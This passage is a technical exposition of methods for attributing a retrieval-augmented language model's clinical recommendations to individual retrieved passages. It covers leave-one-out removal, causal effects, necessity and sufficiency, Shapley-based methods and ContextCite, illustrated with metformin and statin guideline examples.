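A removal test estimates the total effect of one passage's presence on one output measure, for one model and one prompt. This includes every route from the passage to the output. Passage C might directly make the advice against starting more likely. It might also change how the model interprets passage A, or lead the model to begin with a sentence about kidney function that makes a cautious recommendation more likely.

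A tester can block some of these routes. In his lecture, Pearl uses the term controlled direct effect for what remains when the experimenter also fixes an intermediate variable. If that variable is the opening sentence of the answer, the controlled direct effect of C on the decision is:

direct effect of C = P(Y | do(C present), do(opening = s), b) − P(Y | do(C absent), do(opening = s), b)

Here s is the opening sentence that the tester supplies, and Y and b mean the same as before. Suppose that removing C lowers the probability of "do not start" from 0.90 to 0.70 when the model writes each answer from the beginning. The tester then starts both answers with "Kidney function limits the use of metformin", and the probability is 0.94 with C and 0.92 without it. The total effect is 0.20, and the controlled direct effect with that opening is 0.02. This would suggest that C acted largely by changing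 how the answer began.

Scoring only a selected phrase of the original response holds the text before that phrase fixed. The test then measures a controlled direct effect, which excludes any influence the removed passage had through the earlier text, so it could greatly understate the passage's total influence.

### Conclusions that need other evidence

A large effect doesn't show that the model used a passage's medical content. Removing A takes away a kidney threshold, the authority of a drug label, a firm tone and the first position in the list, all at once. To find out which of these mattered, the tester has to change one and keep the others the same. For example, moving A to the end tests its position, and rewriting it in hesitant language tests its tone. The most direct check on content is an altered-passage test, which changes A's medical content.

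A removal test also doesn't show how a source affected the output inside the model. In *Tokengeist*, a high removal-based score means that the target text becomes less probable when the source is removed, not that the model attended to the source. Two models could show the same leave-one-out effect through quite different computations.

An effect for this patient may not hold for others. Pearl gives the example of applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, we can average the effects in each age group, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in that group. The same arithmetic applies to passages. Suppose C has an average effect of 0.20 for patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45, and 0.02 for patients above 45. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the average is 0.11. In a clinic where only one patient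 in ten is in the lower band, it is about 0.04. This calculation assumes that the effects within each band are the same in the test set and the clinic, which a test on one patient can't establish.

A removal test changes the prompt and measures the model's text, so it does not show whether a guideline affected the clinician's decision. The clinician might have already known the rule or might disregard the recommendation. To find out whether the tool's answer changed the prescription, researchers would need an experiment on clinicians, such as one that randomly assigns them to see different versions of the answer.

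### Removing a passage from the prompt or from the library

A developer who wants to know how much the tool depends on a guideline could also delete it from the document library that the search program uses. This is an intervention too, but it happens before the search, so the search program can return a different passage instead. If the tool always sends four passages, the one that ranked fifth (passage E) takes the deleted one's place.

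**Removal after retrieval:** question → search returns A, B, C, D → tester removes C → model receives A, B, D → answer

**Deletion from the library:** developer deletes C → question → search returns A, B, D, E → model receives A, B, D, E → answer

If E is another guideline's advice against starting metformin below an eGFR of 45, removal could have a much larger effect than deletion from the library. The probability of "do not start" might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 after removal but only to 0.89 after deletion. Both effects, 0.20 and 0.01, are correct. If E is instead a review that reports benefits of metformin in kidney disease, deletion could change the advice more than removal does.

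The choice between removing a guideline after retrieval and deleting it from the library depends on the purpose. Removal after retrieval measures what C contributed to the answer the clinician read. Deletion from the library predicts how the tool will behave once a guideline is withdrawn, which matters when a professional society replaces an old edition. Deletion usually affects more than one passage and more than one question, because the developer deletes a whole document and every later search runs without it.

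### But-for causes, necessity and sufficiency

A passage is a but-for cause of a recommendation if the model would not have given that recommendation without it. Pearl notes that civil courts use this idea when they hold a defendant responsible for an injury that, more likely than not, would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) treats "but-for cause" and "necessary cause" as the same thing. It also proves that every but-for cause is a cause under a broader formal definition, usually credited to Joseph Halpern and Pearl. However, some causes under that definition are not but-for causes. If two passages would each have been enough to produce the recommendation, neither is a but-for cause, because the other remains when a tester removes one.

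Because a model's output is partly random, necessity and sufficiency become probabilities. Tian and Pearl define them as follows:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

The leave-one-out effect limits both probabilities but doesn't equal either. In the passage C example, 90 of every 100 answers advise against starting when C is present and 70 do when it is absent. At least 20 of the 90 must therefore depend on C. As many as 30 could, if the 10 answers that don't advise against starting when C is present would do so when it is absent. The probability of necessity is therefore between 20/90 and 30/90, or 0.22 to 0.33. Without C, 30 answers in 100 don't advise against starting,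 and adding C would change between 20 and 30 of them, so the probability of sufficiency is between 0.67 and 1. These ranges treat 0.90 and 0.70 as exact; a real test would add sampling error.

In this example, C is far from necessary but quite likely to be sufficient where the advice would otherwise have been missing. Tian and Pearl explain that courts in civil cases have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as likely with the cause as without it. This guarantees a probability of necessity above 0.5. C would fail that standard, because its ratio is only 0.90/0.70, or about 1.3. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two, which is nearly the same rule when removal lowers the probability.

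"Sufficient" has several stricter meanings. In Tian and Pearl's version, the tester adds C to a prompt that still contains A, B and D. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe a common measure that keeps only the selected parts of the input and records how much the model's confidence falls. Applied to C, this would mean a prompt with C as its only passage. The tester would also need to run the prompt with no passages, since the model might give the same advice from its weights alone. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* uses an even stricter definition, in which the cause must produce the outcome under every possible set of background conditions. Hardly any guideline passage could meet that standard, since some other question or instruction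 would nearly always change the answer.

Rerunning the model without a guideline doesn't show what would have happened in the one run the clinician saw, because every rerun draws new random numbers. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe a way to keep the numbers the same. In their formulation, the software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Changing the model while keeping those numbers gives the text that the same run would have produced after the change. If nobody saved the numbers, their algorithm draws a set consistent with the original text. They applied this to changes inside the model, but the same reasoning applies to a change in the prompt.

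Suppose the decision depends on a single token with two possible values. Removing C lowers the relative score of "do not start", so with the same random numbers no answer can move towards that advice. Exactly 20 of the 90 answers change, which gives a probability of necessity of 0.22. Pairing each run with an unrelated run that lacks C would give 0.30, because 30% of all runs without C give other advice. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the assumed way of drawing tokens. Two mechanisms can give the same probabilities under every intervention but different results for what would have happened in a particular run.

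### The counterfactual attribution score

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a "counterfactual attribution score" for RAG tools. For a claim c and a retrieved document d, the score is:

Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

This is the leave-one-out effect under another name. It is a sensible measure, but Guo is partly wrong to say that the score "operationalises do-calculus". The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains "do" as one that doesn't, so that a researcher can estimate an effect from data without running an experiment. Guo's procedure uses none of these rules, and doesn't need them, because the tester can run the model with and without the document. The procedure instead implements the do-operator, because the tester sets whether the document is present. This makes the score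 interventional in Pearl's scheme, despite "counterfactual" in its name.

Guo also describes the method as activation patching, which usually means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. The procedure in the thesis is simpler, and consists of running the model with and without the document and measuring the change in the logit of the claim's tokens. A logit is a token's raw score before it is converted to a probability, so the formula and the measurement are in different units. If nothing else changes, an increase of 1 in a token's logit raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.73, but from 0.95 only to about 0.98. Guo's cut-off of 0.15 for counting a document as a cause is therefore hard to interpret. In probabilities, passage A would count as a cause of the wording "not recommended", with an effect of 0.30, but not of the decision, with an effect of 0.01.

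The thesis compares the score with two methods that don't involve removal:

| Method | Precision | Counterfactual validity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Gradients | 70.4% | 39.2% |
| Counterfactual attribution score | 87.2% | 68.3% |

Guo reports an advantage of 18.9 percentage points over the best correlational method, but that number is the difference between the new score's precision (87.2) and its validity (68.3). The score's advantage in precision over gradients is 16.8 points, almost exactly the centre of the stated 95% interval of 11.8 to 21.7. That is still a substantial improvement. However, Guo attributes 52% of the 18.9 points to knowledge in the weights and divides the rest between two other explanations, and it isn't clear what that division explains.

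The validity column also deserves some caution. Guo counts a citation as valid in this column only if removing the cited text changes the answer, so the measure would favour a method based on removal. People predicted the model's behaviour 31.4% more accurately with the new score than with attention. This is better evidence that the new score is useful, because prediction is a separate task.

### Prompts that would never occur in use

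The most serious objection to removal tests is that they may measure how a model reacts to prompts it would never receive. If a tool always sends the four best passages, no real search for the metformin question would return B, C and D with an empty place where A had been. The model might hedge because the list starts at number 2, or because its instructions specify four sources. The tester would then mistake an effect of the damaged prompt for an effect of A.

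Research on text classifiers gives this objection some support. An input is out-of-distribution if it doesn't come from the kind of data the model was trained on. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested several ways of removing important words. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, inputs were often flagged as out-of-distribution when the words were erased, masked or replaced with neutral ones, but not when another language model had written fluent replacements.

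Hooker and colleagues argue that when performance falls on edited inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause was the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model, the cause is unambiguous. The tester replaced part of the input, and this changed the prediction. A model for which the edited input was not strange would be a different model with different training.

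This answers the objection as far as causation goes, but Hase and colleagues raise a stronger one. People who read that a word was important expect to learn what the model was trained to treat as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the output may depend heavily on accidents such as the random initial weights. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask symbol that the model never saw during this training. The model's arbitrary reaction to that symbol then affects every importance score.

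One proposed remedy is to train the model on both damaged and intact inputs. Across six datasets, this made the models much more robust to removal but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. A hospital testing a commercial tool can't retrain it, and a developer who retrained it would be testing a new model.

The objection is probably weaker for whole passages than for words. Hase and colleagues kept between 5% and 50% of the words in each text, which often leaves fragments. A prompt with three complete passages is still readable, and many tools already vary the number of passages they send. The tester can check this in the tool's logs. A three-passage prompt is ordinary in form for the model if one query in five produces three passages, but the objection is more serious if every query produces four.

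Removing an unimportant passage, as in the earlier control runs, measures the effect of a shorter list or a missing number. It can't fully reproduce the gap left by an important passage, because a kidney question with no kidney guidance is odder than one that only lacks storage advice. Replacing A with the passage that ranked fifth would make the prompt realistic, but the result would include the effect of the new passage. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a guideline needs to know this combined effect, and deleting the guideline from a test copy of the library produces exactly the prompts that the tool would send after the withdrawal.

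## Passages that repeat or depend on each other

The same rule often appears in several guidelines because professional societies restate drug labels and national bodies adapt each other's recommendations. A search program tends to return these copies together, since restatements of a passage that closely matches a question usually match it nearly as well. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a paper on finding evidence in long illustrated documents, similarly points out that when quotations are retrieved for relevance, copies of the correct one concentrate in the retrieved set. Removing one copy leaves the others in the prompt, so the leave-one-out effect of each can be close to zero even if the model relied heavily on the rule they share.

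### Two passages that state the same rule

In the metformin case, passage A (the drug label) and passage B (the guideline) both advise against starting the drug at this patient's eGFR. Suppose a tester keeps C and D in every prompt and measures how often the model decides "do not start" with each combination of A and B. The probability is 0.40 with neither, 0.90 with only one of them, whichever it is, and 0.92 with both. These figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

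Removing passage A alone lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, so its leave-one-out effect is 0.02. Removing B alone has the same effect. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.52, 13 times the sum of the two single effects. With 100 runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval for A's effect would run from −0.06 to 0.10, and the tester would report no detectable effect for either passage. The interval for removing both would run from 0.41 to 0.63.

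Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) note in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that someone who takes the two near-zero scores to mean that neither document matters may remove both, losing everything they contributed. A developer who shortened prompts this way would delete the metformin rule altogether. Knowledge in the model's weights can act as a further copy that no edit to the prompt removes. *Cited but Unused* lists both this knowledge and the remaining sources as reasons the drop can be small, regardless of which source drove the claim.

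### Overdetermination and actual causes

An outcome is overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Geng and colleagues list overdetermination among the structures for which the but-for test fails. Theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, are meant to handle such cases better.

If removing passages A and B together changes the advice but removing either one alone does not, whether A counts as a cause depends on the definition used. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition lets one test a factor, within limits, under circumstances that did not occur. If B had been missing from the prompt, removing A would have changed the advice, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. Halpern's 2015 definition is stricter because it lets one hold other factors fixed only at their actual values.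 B was in the prompt, and while it stays there, removing A changes nothing, so A alone is not a cause. The pair is a cause, and each passage is part of it.

A tester could apply the 2005 definition by removing A from a prompt that already lacks B, and the 2015 definition by removing A and B together. Either experiment would detect the influence that leave-one-out misses here.

Both definitions assume that the same circumstances always produce the same outcome. A language model meets that condition if the tester keeps its random numbers the same, as in the method of Ravfogel and colleagues. If the decision depends on a single token with two possible values, 100 runs of the full prompt divide as follows:

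- In 40 runs, the model advises against starting with or without A and B.
- In 50 runs, either passage is enough, and the advice changes only if the tester removes both.
- In 2 runs, the advice needs both passages, and removing either one changes it.
- In 8 runs, the model doesn't advise against starting even with both.

The leave-one-out effect counts only the 2 runs that need both passages. The 50 overdetermined runs are invisible to it.

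The same four probabilities also fit another explanation, in which the language model takes the rule from the first passage that states it and uses another passage only if the first is missing. In that case the advice came from A and B was a backup, which philosophers call preemption. Halpern and Pearl's approach can distinguish the two explanations if the causal model includes the intermediate step of whether the language model used B. With that step held at its actual value (B was not used), removing A would change the advice, so A is a cause and B isn't. A tester who sees only prompts and answers cannot hold that step fixed.

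### A definition and the treatment that depends on it

Guidelines also split a rule across passages. In an invented example, passage F of a heart disease guideline puts patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 20% in "category 3". Passage G recommends a high-intensity statin, a strong dose of a cholesterol-lowering drug, for category 3. For a patient whose risk is 22%, the model recommends the high-intensity statin with probability 0.10 with neither passage, 0.15 with either one alone and 0.85 with both.

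The leave-one-out effect of each passage is now 0.70. The two effects add to 1.40, which exceeds both the joint effect of 0.75 and the largest possible change in a probability, 1. The model needs both passages to connect this patient to the treatment, so removing either one loses most of the effect, and adding the two scores counts the same loss twice.

A simple check is to subtract the sum of the single effects from the joint effect. The result would be zero for two passages that act independently. It is 0.48 for A and B and −0.65 for F and G. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) compares search programs using a quantity from information theory with the same signs. That quantity is positive for redundancy, where the programs duplicate each other, and negative for synergy, where they provide something together that neither provides alone.

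Real questions may not fit either pattern neatly. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced and duplicated retrieved passages for questions that need facts from more than one document. GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, using five passages for each. Removing both supporting passages harmed performance far more than removing either one. One would expect the first removal to do most of the harm, as with F and G, so this result suggests that one passage was often enough, perhaps because the model knew or could guess the other fact. But two independent effects would also add up to more than either alone, so a tester who wants to show that the passages interact has to compare the effect of removing both with the sum of the separate effects.

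In Jain and Vedam's experiments, adding a second copy of a passage often left the answers unchanged but still affected how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) suggests that repetition may reinforce a correct answer by making its tokens more probable. A repeated guideline may therefore have some influence even when the recommendation stays the same.

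### Dividing the joint effect with the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game in 1953. Applied to passages, it works like this. Add the passages to the prompt one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one changes the output measure when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

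φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of passages under test, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain passage i, including the empty group. The number of passages in S is |S|, and v(S) is the output measure when the prompt contains only the passages in S and any that the tester never removes, such as C and D. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

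Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, state the four axioms that only this rule satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the joint effect of all the passages under test.
- **Symmetry:** two passages that add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- **Null player:** a passage that never changes the measure receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if one adds two output measures together, each passage's value is the sum of its values for the separate measures.

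Two passages can be added in only two orders. A raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90 if it comes first, and from 0.90 to 0.92 if it comes second. F raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 if it comes first, and from 0.15 to 0.85 if it comes second.

φ(A) = ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) + ½ × (0.92 − 0.90) = 0.26

φ(F) = ½ × (0.15 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.375

B has the same value as A, and G the same as F.

| | A and B (same rule) | F and G (definition and treatment) |
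|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability with either one | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Probability with both | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.26 | 0.375 |

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the axioms generally fail in RAG because documents' contributions depend on one another. That seems to misread additivity, which concerns adding two output measures and doesn't require passages to have separate effects. The passages in both examples above interact strongly, and their values still add up exactly to 0.52 and 0.75.

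The Shapley value can't identify which passage the model used. If the model used the rule from A and would use B only if A were removed, the four probabilities would be the same and both passages would still receive 0.26. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, so it isn't evidence of how the model used the passages. A value of 0.26 also doesn't show that two passages overlap. Two independent passages that each raise the probability by 0.26, from 0.40 to 0.66 to 0.92, would have the same Shapley values. Their leave-one-out effects would be 0.26 instead of 0.02, which is a good reason to report both measures.

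The values also depend on how many copies the search returns. Suppose it finds a second copy of the label, and any two or three of the passages give a probability of 0.92. Each passage then receives 0.52/3, or about 0.17. The label's total rises from 0.26 to 0.35 and the guideline's falls to 0.17, although the second copy adds no new information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also warns that repeated units can inflate credit in removal-based methods. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the Shapley value discourages duplication because each copy receives less credit. Each copy does receive less here, but the two together receive more than the single copy did.

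### How well the scores identify influential groups

Nematov and colleagues tested whether scores for single documents could identify the group of documents whose removal most lowers the log-probability of a model's original response. They gave three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real web searches. Each question came with ten documents, five of which could contribute to the answer. For each group size from two to five, they found the most influential group by trying every possible one, then counted how many of its documents each scoring method ranked at the top.

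Leave-one-out found 52% to 62% of the members, and exact Shapley values found 70% to 80%. The weakness of leave-one-out is clearest for groups of five, where it found only 59% to 61% of the members. Picking five of the ten documents at random would find half on average. Shapley values found 74% to 78%, missing about one member in four.

Nematov and colleagues also wrote questions about fictional places and people, so that the models had to use the documents. When two near-duplicates both contained the answer, whichever came first received the higher score. They call this position bias, but their example suggests another reason. One document describes a greeting as "touching elbows" and the other as an "elbow-touch greeting", and the answer used the wording of whichever came first. Since they measured the probability of the answer's original wording, the score partly reflects which document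 the model copied. Scoring a coded decision instead of the wording would probably give the two documents more equal scores.

Duplicates also scored much like documents that each supplied half of a two-part answer. In both cases, one document scored high and the other somewhat lower. If one passage names the drug and another sets the monitoring schedule, a clinical tester might not be able to tell from the scores whether the passages repeat or complement each other, and would have to read them to find out.

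When one document identified a person and another gave the answer about that person, every method gave more credit to the document with the answer, regardless of their order. Nematov and colleagues regard this as undervaluing the linking document, but the low score can be accurate. Suppose the model sometimes guesses that the statin advice applies, so that the probability is 0.45 with the advice (G) alone and 0.10 with the definition (F) alone. The Shapley values become 0.55 for G and 0.20 for F, because this model does depend less on the definition. That is a warning to clinicians that the model may recommend the treatment without establishing that the patient belongs in the category.

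### Removing every passage that states a recommendation

A more direct remedy for overlapping guidelines is to treat all the passages that state the same recommendation as one unit and remove them together. In the metformin case, the tester would report that removing both statements of the rule against starting the drug (A and B) lowers the probability by 0.52, while removing only A or only B lowers it by 0.02. A hospital can easily see from this that the answer depended on the rule but not on either particular document.

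To form the groups, someone with clinical knowledge should list each passage's population, action and threshold. Similar wording is a poor guide, since A and C look much alike but A concerns starting metformin and C concerns continuing it. Missing a copy is more damaging than including an unrelated passage, because the copy left in can hide the group's effect, as B hid A's. The control should remove the same number of unimportant passages as the group contains, so two for a pair.

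Grouping also reduces the number of prompts. Each passage can be present or absent, so n passages give 2ⁿ possible prompts, including the one with every passage and the one with none.

| Prompts to test | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and each single removal | 6 | 11 |
| The same, plus every pair | 16 | 56 |
| Every combination | 32 | 1,024 |

If the tester has to generate 100 answers per prompt, exact Shapley values for ten passages take 102,400 runs per patient. If the ten passages contain only four distinct recommendations, grouping them by recommendation leaves 16 combinations, which take 1,600 runs. Linear surrogate models also save runs by fitting a simple formula to a sample of the combinations.

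### Cluster Shapley

Ye and Yoganarasimhan automate the grouping with Cluster Shapley, a method they developed as a way to pay the writers whose work an AI summary draws on. It groups documents whose numerical representations lie within a chosen distance of each other, calculates exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value equally among its members.

They tested it on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions per product and the eight most relevant reviews for each question. GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty combinations of reviews and rated how well it covered the relevant information, from 0 to 10. Each summary's score was the average of four ratings. The exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question. In one example, grouping the eight reviews into six clusters cut the combinations from 255 to 63.

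The next table compares cheaper methods with the exact values, which averaged 1.08 points per review. A larger grouping distance produces fewer, broader groups.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average error (%) | Cost relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among reviews | 0.33 | 157.86 | about 0 |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 31.93 | about 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.70 | 0.23 | 26.49 | 0.02 |
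| Cluster Shapley, distance 0.20 | 0.09 | 11.85 | 0.60 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasise percentage errors, which are about five times larger for the equal split than for the split by relevance. In points, the two splits have nearly the same error. The errors in points are probably the better guide, because a percentage error can become enormous when the exact value is close to zero. In points, the coarsest grouping removes about a third of the error with 2% of the computation, and the finer one removes nearly three-quarters with 60%.

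The poor result for relevance fits the findings of *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026), which used approximate Shapley values. Models often ignored the document the search ranked first, or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some set-ups, these mismatches affected more than 70% of questions.

A hospital would need to change two features of Cluster Shapley before using it. The first is its output measure, the quality of a summary, which gives a review a high score for making the summary more informative. To study influence on a recommendation, the tester would instead use the probability of the coded decision, since the method accepts any output measure. The second is the automatic grouping, which is harder to trust. It might group A with C, or join two passages that differ only by the word "not". Each group's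 score is split equally among its passages, so passages that push the advice in opposite directions would then get the same score.

### MaxShapley

Patel and colleagues avoid rerunning the answering model at all. In MaxShapley, a language model breaks the finished answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is the weighted sum, over the key points, of the best rating that any source in the group received:

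U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max rating of point j among the sources in I

This makes the Shapley values quick to calculate. Suppose that for the key point "do not start metformin", A has a rating of 0.9, B 0.8, C 0.2 and D 0. A, B and C all reach 0.2, so they share that amount equally. A and B share the next 0.6, and A alone receives the last 0.1. The values are about 0.47 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.07 for C, which add up to 0.9 before rounding.

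Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question and new human labels for which sources were relevant. On one dataset, its top sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those labelled relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values. Its ranking of the sources agreed strongly with the exact ranking on two datasets and moderately on the third, whose sources even people sometimes found confusing.

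On two of the datasets, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did. Patel and colleagues attribute this to noise in the exact method, which asks a language model to grade a new answer for every combination of sources. In one example, two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Errors in the output measure carry over into Shapley values even when the values are calculated exactly.

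However, the human labels record relevance, and MaxShapley's ratings compare sources with a finished answer, so both concern support. If the model had taken the metformin rule entirely from its weights, A and B would still receive 0.47 and 0.37. The formula also cannot represent synergy, because it never values a group above the sum of its members' separate values. F and G would receive proper credit only if the key points happened to separate the patient's category from the treatment for it. MaxShapley can therefore divide credit for support among overlapping guidelines with little computation, but it does not test their influence.

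## Estimating influence with fewer model runs

A hospital that audits a few dozen answers can test every combination of ten passages, especially if it groups them by recommendation. This is impossible for long contexts. If the tester treats each sentence as a unit, a context of 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Even leave-one-out requires a lot of computation for long contexts. Doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the computation, because it increases both the number of runs and the length of each run. A tool that has to show influence scores beside every live answer can make even fewer extra runs.

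### Fitting a linear model to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates the scores of all sources from a small number of random removals. It fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how the output changes as sources enter or leave the prompt:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences, and draw a random subset. Each source has a probability of 1/2 of staying in.
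2. Put only that subset in the prompt, feed the original response (or one statement from it) back into the language model, and record its probability p.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A linear formula can produce any number, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds have no such limits: 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 2.20.
4. Repeat for n subsets and fit a linear model to the results.
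5. Use the weight of each source as its score.

The fitted model has the form:

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if source 1 is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, w₁ is its weight, d is the number of sources, and b is the prediction for an empty context. The fitting procedure, LASSO, is a linear regression that penalizes large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero.

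In one example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate with 32 subsets of those sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Those 32 were enough because two sentences accounted for most of the effect. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. If the context grew to 980 sentences and the same number mattered, only about half again as many runs would be needed.

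Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the response. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel. A tester could also reuse them for every statement in the answer, so scoring the dose and the monitoring advice separately would take little extra computation.

### What the linear model loses

A linear surrogate assumes that each passage adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever else is in the prompt. This assumption is wrong for passages A and B, which state the same metformin rule, and for F and G, which supply a risk category and the treatment for it. The table compares the earlier probabilities with those from a linear model fitted to all four combinations of each pair, without the LASSO penalty.

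| Passages in the prompt | A and B: actual | A and B: fitted | F and G: actual | F and G: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A and B each receive a weight of 1.42, so the surrogate detects the influence that leave-one-out misses. But it predicts that removing A alone would lower the probability by 0.12, when the actual drop is 0.02. It also overstates the effect of either F or G without the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information.

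ContextCite's weights approximate Banzhaf values, a measure of voting power. A passage's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding it to each possible group of the other passages, with all groups counting equally. When each passage is kept with probability 1/2, every group is equally likely. An ordinary regression over all the groups then gives each passage a weight equal to the average log-odds with it minus the average without it, which is its Banzhaf value in log-odds. ContextCite's weights differ from these values because it samples few groups and LASSO shrinks the weights towards zero.

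The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each group size. It agrees with the Banzhaf value for two passages but can differ for three. If the search returns a second copy of the drug label, as in the earlier example, three passages state the metformin rule. Measured as a change in probability, each passage has a Shapley value of 0.17 and a Banzhaf value of (0.50 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 4, or about 0.14. The Shapley values add up to the joint effect of 0.52, but the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.41. A tester therefore shouldn't present ContextCite weights as shares of a total.

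With random halving, the scores also come from prompts unlike the one the clinician's tool sent. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the subsets keep between 39 and 59. Random halving can reveal some overlap between passages, because B is missing from half of the prompts that contain A. But if five passages state the rule, A is the only copy in just one in 16 of the prompts that contain it, so a sample of 32 subsets would include about one such prompt.

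Kernel SHAP, an older method, fits the same kind of linear model but gives most weight to subsets that contain nearly all or almost none of the sources, so that the model's coefficients estimate Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all subsets equally, as their method does, identified sources whose removal had a larger effect than those Kernel SHAP identified, particularly when they used few subsets.

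### Two measures of quality

Researchers usually compare these methods on two measures. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less probable the original response becomes when the tester removes the k highest-scoring sources:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the source scores predict the response's probability on new random subsets of the sources. The tester adds up the scores of the sources in each subset and ranks the subsets by their totals. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between this predicted ranking and the ranking by the response's actual probability given each subset. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

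Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They used a Llama model and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, text similarity and gradients (how sensitive the response's probability is to tiny changes in each source's numerical representation). Using more subsets sometimes improved the results further.

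Both measures favour methods based on removal over attention and similarity. When k is 1, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop, because leave-one-out scores each guideline by that same drop. It can lose when k is larger. In the metformin case, it would rank C (0.20) above A and B (0.02 each), although removing A and B together has an effect of 0.52. The LDS favours ContextCite because it tests how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, and ContextCite fits its weights to removals of the same kind.

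Scoring methods this way is reasonable if influence simply means the effect of removal. But a high score on either measure doesn't resolve the objection that removal creates unnatural prompts. If a model hedged whenever the passage numbered 1 was missing, a method would score higher on both measures for ranking that passage first, regardless of the passage's content.

The LDS can also hide the errors in the previous table. For both pairs, the surrogate ranks the four combinations correctly, so its LDS is a perfect 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few subsets and checking the surrogate against them, for example with the LDS. A clinical tester would do better to compare the predicted and actual probabilities as well.

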